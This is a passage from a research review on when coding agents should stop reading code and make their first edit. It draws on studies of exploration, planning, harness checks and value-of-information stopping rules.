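If reading takes ten steps and an edit with its test takes two, the agent should edit first whenever the edit has a better than one in six chance of being right. This understates the case for editing first, because a failed test usually teaches the agent something that would reduce the reading left to do, and even full reading doesn't guarantee a correct fix.

But the calculation also assumes that the test catches every wrong edit. The matplotlib agent's changes passed the tests it had written itself, because those tests checked its own idea of the problem. In the Django escape() task, even the developers' tests missed the damage to urlize(). An agent that edits early and stops at the first passing test relies on that test to cover everything it hasn't read. Editing early is therefore most attractive in projects with thorough tests and riskiest when a mistake would show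 up only in untested code.

Strong models may sometimes need neither long reading nor repeated tests. In the 19-agent study, Trae running Doubao-Seed-Code resolved 78.5% of the tasks, close to the top of the ranking, with only 0.1% of its steps used for checks. Most of the other successful agents made a habit of testing. Mehtiyev and Assunção take Trae's result to mean that the model could produce correct fixes without learning from test results, although their rules for sorting commands may have missed some of its tests.

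### When reading goes too far

Agents can spend so long exploring that they never submit a fix. Ma and colleagues found this while setting up their experiment in mini-SWE-agent, where agents tended to use their full limit of 120 commands per request on exploration and submit nothing. They fixed this by adding a line to every result showing how many commands the agent had used. They don't report how often the problem had occurred, but the count added no information about the code, so the agents must have lacked a reason to stop exploring.

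Reading also costs money, and much of what an agent reads may not help it write the fix. In Sam-Bodden's experiment, published in July 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well when it saw mainly the parts to be edited as when it saw whole files. With whole files, the code shown across all tasks came to 93,700 tokens per resolved task, compared with 19,300 for the shorter version.

The model resolved 23 of the 70 tasks when it was given an outline of the rest of each file, with the names of its classes and functions, and 25 when the rest was left out. Sam-Bodden had predicted that the outline would help. A difference this small means little, because six tasks had a different outcome when Sam-Bodden repeated one version of the experiment exactly.

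Sam-Bodden chose the code by looking at the reference fix, so the experiment is better evidence of what an agent should keep in its prompt when it edits than of how much it should explore beforehand.

A late first edit can also mean that the agent is struggling. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) reports on methods that shorten the output of an agent's tools to save money. With one of them, the agent made its first edit an average of 0.94 turns later, repeated more of its searches and more often went back to searching after it had started editing. It seems to have waited longer because the shortened output left out things it needed.

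In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents also explored more and resolved fewer tasks when the repositories were disguised. When agents only had to answer questions about the code, disguising it raised the number of actions by 18% to 43% and lowered scores by 0.75 to 4.64 points. In both studies, something made the code harder to understand, and the agent responded by looking at more of it. Anyone who saw only the trajectories might conclude that the extra reading had done harm.

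### Duplicate code that passes the tests

The studies so far judge a fix mostly by whether it passes tests, and tests can't show whether the agent duplicated code the project already had. If the code is duplicated, developers will later have to fix the same bug in both copies, and they may not know the second one exists. An agent that read more widely might avoid such duplication without improving its resolve rate.

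Ma and colleagues measured how often it happens. They built 75 series of five requests. Each request asked for three new functions in an established Python library. The agent began every request in a new session, but its earlier code stayed in the project. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote each request and a reference solution that called existing functions, some from the original library and some that the agent should have written earlier. The requests never named the library's functions, but from the second one on they listed the functions that the agent had written, with a short description of each. The researchers checked whether the agent called the same existing functions as the reference solution.

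Four models in two harnesses handled 3,000 requests in total. On the first request, agents opened 83.6% of the library functions that the reference solution used. By the fifth, they opened only 35.4%. Their use of those functions fell much less, and GPT-5.6 Terra's use in mini-SWE-agent rose slightly, from 61.7% to 64.3%. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents copied the calls from their own earlier code. If so, reading less did little harm here, because the agents were relying on what they had read in earlier sessions.

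Agents had a different problem with their own functions. They opened nearly all of them at every stage, but the share they called fell from 83.9% on the second request to 69.1% on the fifth. The measure of opening was lenient, since viewing a single line of a function counted, but the agents still had a list of these functions and had looked at the files that contained them.

Many agents then wrote the same logic again. Ma and colleagues counted an existing function as rewritten if the new code didn't call it but called at least 80% of the functions it calls. The share of series with at least one rewritten function rose from 13.8% after the first request to 50.8% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed. The rule is approximate because two functions can use the same helpers for different purposes, and a short duplicate may be easier to maintain than a connection between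 distant parts of a project. But such exceptions probably don't account for most of the rewritten functions, given that half of all series had at least one by the fifth request.

Showing the agent more code didn't solve the problem. In a further test with Qwen3.7-Plus in OpenCode, the researchers varied what each request said about the agent's earlier work:

| Information about earlier functions | Own functions reused | Library functions opened | Tests passed |
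|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Names and short descriptions | 67.8% | 35.1% | 71.9% |
| Complete source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 70.2% |

The agent reused its own functions no more often when given their complete source code than when given no information. A list of their names and descriptions more than doubled the rate. The wording may explain part of this, because the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code did not. But with the list, the agent opened about half as many files as it did with no information, and it used fewer of the library's own functions (50.5% compared with 58.9%).

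## What makes agents investigate further before they edit?

Developers can try to get an agent to investigate further before its first edit in several ways, from adding a sentence to the prompt to having the harness block the edit. Some of these methods give the agent information it would have missed. Others only delay the edit, and an agent that learns nothing in the meantime will probably make the same edit later.

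### Instructions to read first or to stop searching

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's current models, includes a sample prompt that tells Claude to read the relevant files before answering questions about a codebase, and never to speculate about code it hasn't opened. The prompt makes an exception if Claude is certain of the answer, so it does little when an agent is certain but wrong. Another sample prompt tells Claude not to change any files until the user clearly asks for changes. This delays the edit but doesn't specify what Claude should read beforehand.

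OpenAI has published more specific criteria, though the most specific ones were meant to reduce searching. Its *GPT 5 prompting guide*, from August 2025, described GPT-5 as thorough by default when gathering context and offered a prompt for users who wanted less of this. The prompt tells the agent to start with a broad search and then run several narrower ones at once. It lists two signs that the agent can stop early:

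- It can name the exact content to change.
- About 70% of the top search results point to the same area.

OpenAI's *GPT 5 for coding cheatsheet* also suggested giving the model a budget of tool calls.

These signs show that an agent has found a place to edit, but not that it knows what the edit will affect. Trae could have named escape() as the function to change and still overlooked urlize(). Search results can also point to the same wrong place if the code there shares many words with the issue report.

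OpenAI's later guides are less exact. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* gives a full prompt for a coding agent, with an instruction to "read enough context before changing a file" but no definition of "enough". Under this prompt, the agent should also decide which files it needs before opening any, read them together, and look for existing code before writing a new helper function. If it keeps rereading or re-editing the same files without progress, it should stop and report to the user.

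OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* introduced "retrieval budgets", which are stopping rules for search. In the sample rule, the model searches again only for certain reasons, such as a missing fact or a particular piece of code it has to read. OpenAI wrote this rule for ordinary questions, where a wrong answer doesn't break a program.

OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no criterion for how much to read. In its sample prompts, OpenAI tells the model to favour action and make reasonable, reversible assumptions. It also tells the model to reuse existing code, and to preserve the behaviour callers rely on before consolidating or removing anything. An agent can't follow that last instruction without finding the callers, so it may lead to more useful reading than a general request to be thorough. Neither company reports how much these reading instructions improve fixes.

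### Guidance files in the repository

Instructions can also come from the project. Many repositories contain a file of advice for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to OpenAI, Codex adds these files to the conversation before the user's request, starting with the user's general instructions and ending with those for the folder where the agent is working.

Besides instructions to read, a guidance file can include facts that would take a long search to find, such as how to run the tests or which functions developers have to change together. A note in Django's repository that urlize() reverses the formatting of escape() would have given Trae the fact it missed. But someone has to know about the connection and write it down before the agent needs it.

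*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (February 2026) tested several agents on SWE-bench and on a new benchmark made from repositories whose developers actively used instruction files such as AGENTS.md. The agents generally followed the instructions, and explored and tested more as a result, but they didn't produce significantly more working fixes. This is some of the most direct evidence on instructions, because it separates whether agents follow them from whether following them helps.

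*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (July 2026) cites a larger study of Claude agents that also found context files had no significant effect on correctness. It notes that this doesn't prove the files have no effect, because researchers would have to choose the smallest effect that matters and show that the real effect is probably smaller. Its own experiment compares putting the whole file in the prompt with giving the agent a hint about where to find guidance. The harness first removes the original file from the project so that the agent can't find it another way.

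Giving an agent a file can also lead it to read less code. When Ma and colleagues gave an agent a list of its earlier functions, it opened fewer of the library's own functions. That is fine if the list contains everything the agent needs, but risky if it is out of date.

### Tools that refuse to edit an unread file

An agent can ignore an instruction to read a file before editing it, but a harness can enforce the rule by making the edit fail. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness with a read-before-write check, which blocks the agent from editing or overwriting an existing file that it hasn't read in the current session. The harness also stores a hash of the file's contents to detect whether something else has changed the file since the agent read it.

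This check prevents an agent from guessing what a file contains, which can matter a lot if the agent is about to overwrite the whole file. But it covers only the file the agent has already chosen to edit. It would have let Trae change escape() and the matplotlib agent edit the display code, since both had read those files.

Fan and colleagues kept the check on whenever agents used the harness's file tools, so they did not measure its effect. In a related experiment, they replaced the file tools with a plain shell, which also removed the check. The largest model they tested, Nemotron-3 550B, then resolved 69.4% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 65.8%, at about half the cost. For this model, any harm from losing the check was smaller than the benefit of using the shell.

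Two other models did much worse with the shell, but probably for different reasons. Nemotron-3 30B fell from 25.2% to 10.2%, in part because it kept calling tools that no longer existed. Mistral Medium 3.5 fell from 68.6% to 45.4%, and about a third of its runs ended without any edit, so a read-before-write check couldn't have helped those runs.

### Plans and read-only modes

Some harnesses go further and temporarily block all edits. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads and searches, then proposes a plan for the user to approve. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* suggests a similar policy as a prompt, which tells the model to inspect the relevant material and report back without changing anything when the user asks it to explain, diagnose or plan something.

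A read-only mode guarantees a delay before editing, but how much the agent learns in that time depends on what it decides to read. It can open one file and write a confident plan. *Separate Discovery From Editing*, a practitioner's guide, goes slightly further by recommending that the agent make a targeted read-only pass, summarise what controls the change, and then edit only what it has confirmed. The guide also recommends keeping this reading in proportion to the risk, because a small mechanical edit may need very little.

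The plan also lets the user catch mistakes before the agent edits anything. If it mentions only escape(), a user who knows Django could object. This depends on the user's knowledge, and it doesn't help if the user approves plans without reading them. There appears to be no controlled test of whether read-only modes improve fixes. The closest evidence is from Zechner's sessions, which had no comparison group.

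Fan and colleagues tested a milder form of planning in September 2026. They instructed the model to write a plan before its first action and gave it a tool for updating the plan. Their harness showed the model the current plan at every turn but did not prevent it from editing early. The comparison condition omitted the planning instructions, the reminders and the tool. Each model attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once under each condition.

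| Model | Resolved without plan | Resolved with plan | Ended without an edit, no plan | Ended without an edit, with plan | Cost per task, no plan | Cost per task, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | 68.6% | 27.8% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | 15.6% | 24.4% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | 1.4% | 2.4% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
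| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Without planning, half of the smallest model's runs ended within 5 turns; with planning, the median was 40. Planning also cut the share of runs that ended while the model was still trying to locate the code from 58.4% to 10.4%. The model's main problem was therefore stopping too early. The plan kept it working long enough to find the code and attempt a fix, and it probably gathered more information simply because it ran longer.

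The two strongest models ran longer without a plan. Nemotron-3 550B took a median of 108 turns without one and 74 with one, and Mistral took 68 and 53. Fan and colleagues labelled the agents' activity at each turn and found that most of the extra turns were checks made after an edit. Planning hardly affected how these models located the code, but it made them stop sooner once they had a fix. The small drops in resolve rate were not statistically significant.

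Planning prompts may have the opposite effect on other models. OpenAI recommends removing any instruction for GPT-5.3-Codex to tell the user its plan at the start, because this can make the model stop before it finishes the task. The model can still keep a plan in a separate tool, but OpenAI's prompt tells it to skip that tool for roughly the easiest quarter of tasks.

### Sending another agent to explore

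A harness can also have a separate agent, often called a subagent, read the code and report what it found. This keeps most of what the subagent read out of the main agent's prompt. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that Claude's context window fills up fast and that performance falls as it does.

However, Sam-Bodden's test of summaries suggests that the report may leave out what matters. When Xu and colleagues had a second copy of the model do the searching, the broader exploration didn't noticeably raise the resolve rate.

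*PAUSE* tests SHERLOC, a system that runs a diagnostic search before the repair begins and passes the findings to the agent that writes the fix. The repairing agent, Qwen3-coder, resolved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with SHERLOC's findings and 45.6% without them. The search used a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, so a stronger one might have helped. Still, the result shows that more investigation can lead to fewer successful fixes if the investigating agent draws the wrong conclusions.

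Advice about subagents has to change with the model. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 may start subagents to explore code when a direct text search would be faster and sufficient. GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, may delegate less than users want.

### Blocking the first edit

PAUSE, a system from October 2026, combines a forced stop with advice from a second model. Its designers first looked at 500 runs of Qwen3-coder, a small coding model, on SWE-bench Verified. In the 476 runs where the agent used the file editor on the project's source code, the first such request came at a median of 60% of the run, and four fifths of these requests came after the halfway point. (This leaves out edits made through the shell.)

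The agents had therefore usually done a lot of reading and testing before they tried to edit, and they still failed about half of the tasks. The designers' aim was to help the agent use what it had already found. The system works in five steps:

1. The harness checks each action that the agent proposes. When the agent first asks to edit a source file, the harness blocks the request.
2. It sends the issue report and a record of the agent's work so far to a second model, the planner. The record leaves out the blocked edit and the reasoning that came with it.
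3. The planner writes a short plan that names the likely cause, the code to change and the intended repair. It has no tools, so it can't open any files or run any code itself.
4. The harness adds the plan to the agent's conversation as a message from the user.
5. The agent continues with everything it had before. It may follow the plan, read more code or propose the same edit again. The harness doesn't interrupt it a second time.

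The main test used Qwen3-coder as the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner and SWE-agent as the harness. It also included two rival methods, LivePlan and SICA. LivePlan calls on an advisor when it detects signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or a skipped phase of work. SICA has an overseer that reviews the run at intervals and decides whether to intervene. The researchers didn't test a third method, SWE-PRM, which reviews the run at fixed intervals.

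| Method | Resolved, Verified | Cost of advice | Resolved, Multilingual | Cost of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 50.2% | none | 28.3% | none |
| LivePlan | 61.8% | $26.10 | 39.3% | $16.41 |
| PAUSE | 65.0% | $26.13 | 43.0% | $23.68 |
| SICA | 67.6% | $231.71 | 44.3% | $159.63 |

PAUSE raised the number of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified from 251 to 325, a gain of 14.8 percentage points (29% in relative terms). On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, it raised the number from 85 to 129, a gain of 14.7 points (52% in relative terms). In OpenHands, the gain on Verified was 16.8 points. The paper's abstract gives the gains as percentages, but they are percentage points.

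In Pi, the gain was only 6.0 points. The researchers think one likely reason is that the agent sometimes changed source code through the shell before it used the editor, so it never received a plan. They didn't measure how often this happened, but the explanation fits Thupakula's finding that the rule often did not trigger in Pi.

The advice cost about 5 cents per task on Verified and 8 cents on Multilingual, not including the cost of running the agent. With PAUSE, the agent used 5.3% fewer tokens in SWE-agent but 4.9% more in OpenHands and Pi.

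The abstract describes PAUSE as more effective than LivePlan, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.11 on Verified and 0.18 on Multilingual). SICA's small lead over PAUSE could also be due to chance, but its advice cost about nine times as much on Verified, and the agent used nearly twice as many tokens. All three methods did far better than no advice, which suggests that help from a strong model matters more than the rule for when to provide it.

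### The pause or the planner?

The researchers also resumed failed runs from the agent's last recorded reasoning before its first source edit, which let them vary the advice while keeping the starting point the same. The table shows how many of the failed tasks Qwen3-coder and a second agent, Devstral-small, each then solved.

| What the agent received | Qwen3-coder, of 223 | Devstral-small, of 174 |
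|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 14 |
| A request to reconsider its reasoning | 13 | 17 |
| A plan from its own model | 12 | 20 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 | 12 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 29 |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 53 |

Qwen3-coder solved 3 more tasks with a plan from the same model than with no plan, and 70 more with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol. For Devstral-small, the increases were 6 and 39. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the stronger planner, and a small part comes from stopping to plan.

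This comparison may understate what an agent can gain from its own plan, because it uses only tasks that the same model had already failed. The researchers didn't repeat it in live runs on the full benchmark, where the split could be different.

Plans from a weak planner can make results worse. Over all 500 tasks, resuming runs with plans from Qwen3-30B-Thinking gave a resolve rate of 43.4%, down from the agent's original 45.6%. Of 178 resumed runs that had originally succeeded, 26 failed with this model's plans, compared with 10 with GPT-5.6 Sol's plans and 10 with no plan.

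The timing of the plan seems to matter less than its quality. On 161 failed tasks, the researchers compared four points at which to resume the run with a new plan from GPT-5.6 Sol. Resuming at PAUSE's usual point solved 56 tasks, compared with 43 after 20% of the original run, 50 just before the first edit, and 50 after 90% of the run.

None of the alternative times for giving the plan differed significantly from the usual one, even in larger paired comparisons (the smallest p-value was 0.12, for the early plan). The early plan may well be worse, since the planner has seen less of the investigation. But the plan at 90% did nearly as well as the usual one, even though it usually arrived after the agent had started editing, so the results don't show that the advice has to come before the first edit.

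Another comparison supports this. The researchers gave the same GPT-5.6 Sol plans to new agents that had not yet read anything. These agents started from the original code, with no memory of the failed run, and solved 81 of the 223 tasks, compared with 79 for the resumed runs. They had a larger budget and used 22% more tokens, so reusing the old investigation saves money, but it didn't lead to more solved tasks.

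Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's help may also have come from memorized fixes rather than reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark's issues and fixes are public, so a planner may have been trained on them. A plan based on a memorized fix could contain information that the agent had never found. The researchers also don't report how many of the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved by itself, which a user would want to know before paying for both models.

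PAUSE's planner sees only what the agent has already seen, so PAUSE doesn't directly make the agent learn more about the code. If the agent never came across urlize(), the planner can recommend looking for other affected code but can't check whether there is any. The planner can still correct a wrong conclusion. On a task like matplotlib-23476, where the agent had found the right file but misjudged the cause, a better reading of the same evidence might have been enough.

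Another experiment suggests that this is common. The researchers took the reasoning from a successful run and inserted it into a failed run on the same task, just before the first edit. In 64 of 97 pairs, at least one of three attempts to continue the failed run succeeded. The borrowed reasoning may have included facts that only the successful agent had found, so this result doesn't prove that the failed runs had seen all the code they needed.

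### Why instructions help stronger models less

Fan and colleagues cite research showing that some prompting strategies for software engineering become less useful, or even harmful, as models improve. Their planning results fit this, since the plan nearly doubled the smallest model's resolve rate but left the strongest models' rates roughly unchanged.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved toward recommending fewer instructions in prompts. In a sample of internal tests of coding agents, OpenAI found that shorter system prompts raised GPT-5.6's scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. OpenAI doesn't specify which instructions it removed, so the result doesn't show whether telling agents to read first helps. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.6 explores more before acting than earlier models did, and recommends deleting old prompts that encourage thoroughness. Claude Opus 5 checks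 its own work without a reminder, and leftover instructions to check can make it check too much.

Stronger models probably already do most of what a general instruction asks for, so telling them to read more adds work without giving them much that they need. It is less likely that they ignore instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than its earlier models, and as more sensitive to what it finds in files such as AGENTS.md. A badly worded line in one of these files can make it stop work early, so OpenAI strongly recommends auditing them.

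Specific information should stay useful for longer, because even a better model can't find what isn't in the repository. OpenAI asks for this kind of information when it advises users of GPT-6.2 to describe the behaviour that existing callers rely on. For example, Django's developers could tell an agent that projects outside the repository depend on the exact output of a function.

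## What rule should tell an agent that it knows enough to edit safely?

The prompts that OpenAI and Anthropic publish mostly let the agent judge when it has read enough. Decision theory offers a more exact rule, which is to keep looking as long as the loss you expect to avoid by looking exceeds the cost of looking. That expected loss avoided is called the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026), which applies the idea to agents that question their users, traces it to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966).

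Under this rule, a fact has value only if it could change the agent's action for the better, a condition the marginal value theorem doesn't impose.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent is about to change a function, and there is a probability p that the change will break a caller the agent hasn't seen. A search counts as a loss of 1 unit. If there is such a caller, the search finds it 80% of the time, and the agent adjusts its edit so that nothing breaks. If the agent misses the caller and the tests catch the failure, the repair counts as a loss of 5. If the failure reaches users, the loss is 100.

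With tests that catch 90% of failures, the average failure costs 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5. A search therefore saves 0.8 × p × 14.5, or 11.6p, before subtracting its own cost. With no tests, every failure costs 100 and a search saves 80p.

| Chance of breaking an unseen caller | Failures that tests catch | Expected loss avoided | Cost of searching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 3.48 | 1 | Search |
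| 5% | 90% | 0.58 | 1 | Edit |
| 5% | None | 4.00 | 1 | Search |

In the second row, the agent edits even though it may break something, because searching would on average take more work than it saves. In the third row, the risk of breaking a caller is the same, but there are no tests, so the agent should search. Two agents that have read the same code can therefore be right to make different choices.

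In general, the agent should search if

p · d · L > c,

where d is the chance that the search finds the problem, L is the average cost of a failure and c is the cost of the search. With the tests, searching pays if p is above 8.6%. Without them, it pays above 1.25%. If the action were a command that could destroy customer records, at a cost of 10,000 with no way to undo it, a search would pay at any risk above 0.0125%.

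### What if the search finds nothing?

An empty search is some evidence that there is no caller to break. The new probability is

p′ = 0.2p / (0.2p + 1 − p).

One empty search lowers the risk from 30% to 7.9%. With the tests, a second search would save 0.92, too little to justify it, so the agent should edit. Without the tests, a second search would save 6.3 and a third 1.3. If all three find nothing, the risk is 0.3% and a fourth isn't worthwhile.

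This assumes each search has an independent 80% chance of success. Repeating the same text search would return the same results, so the agent has to look in a different way, perhaps by following imports or running the program.

The calculation also covers only one search at a time. Sometimes two facts are useful only together, as when a settings file names a module and the module's code shows what the edit would break. Neither search seems worthwhile by itself, so an agent that evaluates them separately would skip both.

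### Can a model estimate the odds?

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether models can make this kind of calculation. In its simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can choose a box immediately or check one first, which shrinks the prize by a known fraction. Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best strategy in 94% of cases when the prompt gave the odds for each box, and in 23% when it didn't. Nobody could reliably find the best strategy without the odds, so the 94% is the more useful result. It shows that the model could weigh the loss from checking against its uncertainty when it had the odds.

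The model did worse when it had to estimate the odds itself. In a coding task, it had to load a data file without knowing its format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the values. It could test one feature of the format, or run its code and see whether it worked. Each option carried a penalty, and the relative size of the two penalties varied, but the model always tested first. Training it with rewards that included the penalties didn't change this.

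Ding and colleagues then added a second, much smaller model that estimated the likely format from the file's name. Given these estimates, the agent sometimes ran its code first, and did so less often when running code carried a higher penalty. The average reward rose only slightly, from 0.229 to 0.240 without training and from 0.259 to 0.268 with it.

The model's stated confidence was a poor substitute for such estimates. On factual questions, it differed from the model's accuracy by an average of 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjusting it using earlier results cut the gap to 0.029.

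A harness could make the same adjustment for code by recording how often edits went wrong when an agent rated them safe. But this record is most likely to miss the worst failures, which are the ones that tests don't catch. *CaRT* (2025), which is about teaching models when to stop gathering information, cites earlier work showing that stopping at the right time depends on accurate estimates of value.

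*Termination Lag* (November 2026) found that the first edit was already correct in 38% to 82% of runs that reached a correct fix at some point. The share across all runs must be lower, because these figures leave out runs that never reached a correct fix.

### Do agents notice when something is missing?

An agent wouldn't need exact odds if it could at least tell when it hasn't seen enough. The scores that search tools give their results don't reliably show this. *Agent Retrieval Bench*, from July 2026, includes 50 real issues whose solution lay outside the repository, so the best response to a search was to return nothing. The paper tested a rule that made three search tools return nothing whenever their best match scored below a cutoff.

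With a cutoff, one embedding-based tool correctly returned nothing for 94% of these issues, but it also returned nothing for most searches that did have an answer in the repository. The overall share of searches it handled correctly fell from 49% to 33%, and the other two tools also did worse. A file can closely resemble the issue report without containing what the agent needs.

In the same benchmark, agents using GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reached none of the needed files in 27% to 35% of tasks. A small follow-up suggests they sometimes stopped too early. GPT-5.5 could make up to 16 tool calls to find the files for each of 45 tasks. It made an average of 3.7 and reached a needed file in 51% of tasks. When the researchers first showed it randomly chosen irrelevant files, it averaged 8.5 calls and reached a needed file in 73% of tasks.

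The irrelevant files contained none of the needed code, so the agent must have found it by searching more. But its final selection of files was only slightly better, and the researchers ran each condition once per task.

Agents can also recognise that a search is failing and keep searching anyway. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents factual questions and a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. When the tool returned only irrelevant text, the agents whose judgments they recorded called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point, but it got 114 right when the harness made it answer.

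Telling smaller models their action limit made them wait until the last action to answer. When the limit was doubled from 8 actions to 16, they used the extra actions but got no more answers right. The stopping point reliably followed the evidence only when the harness forced the agent to answer after five results it had judged useless. Without help, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model tested that adjusted its stopping point to the evidence, and it did so only partly.

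The results suggest that asking an agent whether it has enough information won't help much unless the harness acts on the answer. They may not fully apply to code editing, because these agents searched for too long, the opposite of editing too early, and answering a question from memory is safer than changing code from memory.

### Do a model's internal states show what is coming?

A model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, might contain information about its chances of success that its output doesn't state. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) looked for this information in two models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the hidden states whether the code would pass its tests. The probes didn't predict when the agent would edit.

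Given one moment when the code was correct and one when it wasn't, the best probe scored the correct one higher 83% of the time (chance is 50%). Another probe was used to detect signs that the agent had broken a previously passing test. For one model, it made the right choice up to 75% of the time.

Silva and colleagues also found that probes could predict the state of the code about 25 steps ahead better than chance. For one model, accuracy at that distance was about 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on SWE-bench Pro. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising the current state of the code rather than predicting a later one, because the median run had only two edits, so the code was often the same 25 steps later.

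A harness could in principle use a probe to delay an edit that looks likely to fail, but it would need access to the model's internals and a signal much stronger than 55%. The probes learned from test results, so they offer no direct evidence about failures that the tests miss. The results also don't show that the agent uses this information when it chooses what to do.

### Simpler stopping rules

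Since agents estimate the odds poorly, a simpler rule might work better. The table applies four such rules to the worked example, assuming that every search finds nothing. "Good tests" means tests that catch 90% of failures.

| Rule | 30% risk, good tests | 5% risk, good tests | 5% risk, no tests | 30% risk, no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 1 search | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Fixed budget of two searches | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
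| Checklist with one search for callers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop when a search doesn't change the plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit once the risk is 5% or less | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A fixed search limit prevents endless exploration, but it wastes searches on safe edits and allows too few for risky ones. Agents may also treat the limit as a target, as the smaller models did when Zhang, Wan and colleagues doubled it.

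A checklist might require the agent to find the function's callers and the tests that cover it, and to state its invariants (conditions that must stay true after the edit). Its main advantage is that the agent looks for callers even when it doesn't suspect a problem. But a checklist covers only the dangers its author thought of. Searching for calls to Django's escape() doesn't directly reveal which code depends on the format of its output. An item about invariants might have led Trae to search for that format and find urlize(). An agent can also complete an item badly, for example by stating the wrong invariant.

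The rule "stop when new reads change nothing" fails if the agent is reading in the wrong place, as the matplotlib agent was. In the last column of the table, the rule stops the agent after one search, although two more would be worthwhile.

The last rule, a confidence threshold, accounts for the risk of a failure but not for how bad the failure would be, so it gives the same result with and without tests. Setting the threshold at 8.6% with tests and 1.25% without would fix this and reproduce the first row exactly. The agent would still need a good estimate of the risk.

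People use similar rules. Pitts and Browne (1998), in *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination*, describe four that systems analysts might use when they question a client about a new system:

- Magnitude threshold: stop when you feel sure enough.
- Difference threshold: stop when the latest piece of information adds too little.
- Mental list: stop when you have covered every item on a list in your head.
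- Representational stability: stop when your picture of the problem no longer changes.

The paper's abstract reports that analysts stopped too early, but according to its results section, the analysis was still under way. The completed study, *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation* (Pitts and Browne, 2004), observed 54 practising analysts. Some stopping rules were associated with more complete requirements than others, and experience affected which rule an analyst used. The analysts weren't assigned a rule, so the better results may have come from the analysts rather than the rules.

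The best rule may also depend on the task. *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality* (Gerhart and Windsor, 2017) repeated an earlier study of people searching online for a television, a map and a job, which had linked the rules people used to how structured the task was. *How much information* argues more broadly that simple rules that ignore most of the available information can be accurate in settings that suit them. A short checklist would suit a project in which nearly all breakages come through direct calls, but not one whose parts communicate through text formats and settings files.

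### Can an agent price a risk it doesn't suspect?

The main objection to the value-of-information rule is that the agent must estimate the probability of something it may never have thought of. An agent that doesn't consider that it may have missed a caller will in effect set p to zero, and the rule will then favor editing even if such a caller exists.

One reply is that the agent can estimate the risk of an edit without suspecting a particular caller. If 20 of a project's last 400 changes to shared functions broke something elsewhere, the agent can start from a 5% risk for the next one. Ding and colleagues' second model helped in the same way, by using past files to estimate the format of a new one. But an average doesn't account for differences between edits. A change to escape(), whose output passes through much of Django, is probably riskier than most, and the record won't include new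 kinds of failure.

Another reply is that exploring can itself lead an agent to suspect that something is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured facts in coding and database tasks, then gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person about them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. A modest amount of routine exploration can therefore be worthwhile even if the agent has no particular worry, although Claude still missed 39% of the gaps when it could explore.

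A third option is to make mistakes less damaging, which works even for risks that nobody has thought of. A team can add tests, release a change to a few users first, or keep a quick way to restore the old version. In the worked example, going from no tests to good ones reduces the average damage per failure from 100 to 14.5. This is harder for a library such as Django, because its developers can't easily take back a release once other projects have installed it.

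These replies weaken the objection without removing it. They also suggest that the agent shouldn't do the calculation itself before each edit. A team could instead use the rule in advance to decide which checks each kind of edit requires, and have the harness enforce them. Renaming a private variable in well-tested code might require no checks, while changing what a public function returns might require searches for its callers and for code that relies on its output format.

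### When should an agent ask a person?

Some information isn't in any file, such as the function name that the hidden tests for pylint-4551 required. The rule for searches also applies to asking a person, except that c now includes the interruption and d is the chance that the person knows the answer.

A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same code. *CONTRA* (2026) builds on this by generating many possible questions, keeping those whose answers would change how the program behaves, then choosing among them or stopping. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) similarly proposes that the agent look for unusual inputs on which two reasonable readings of the request would produce different behaviour, and ask which behaviour the person wants. It also recommends asking for more guidance when a deployed system meets a case that earlier guidance doesn't cover.

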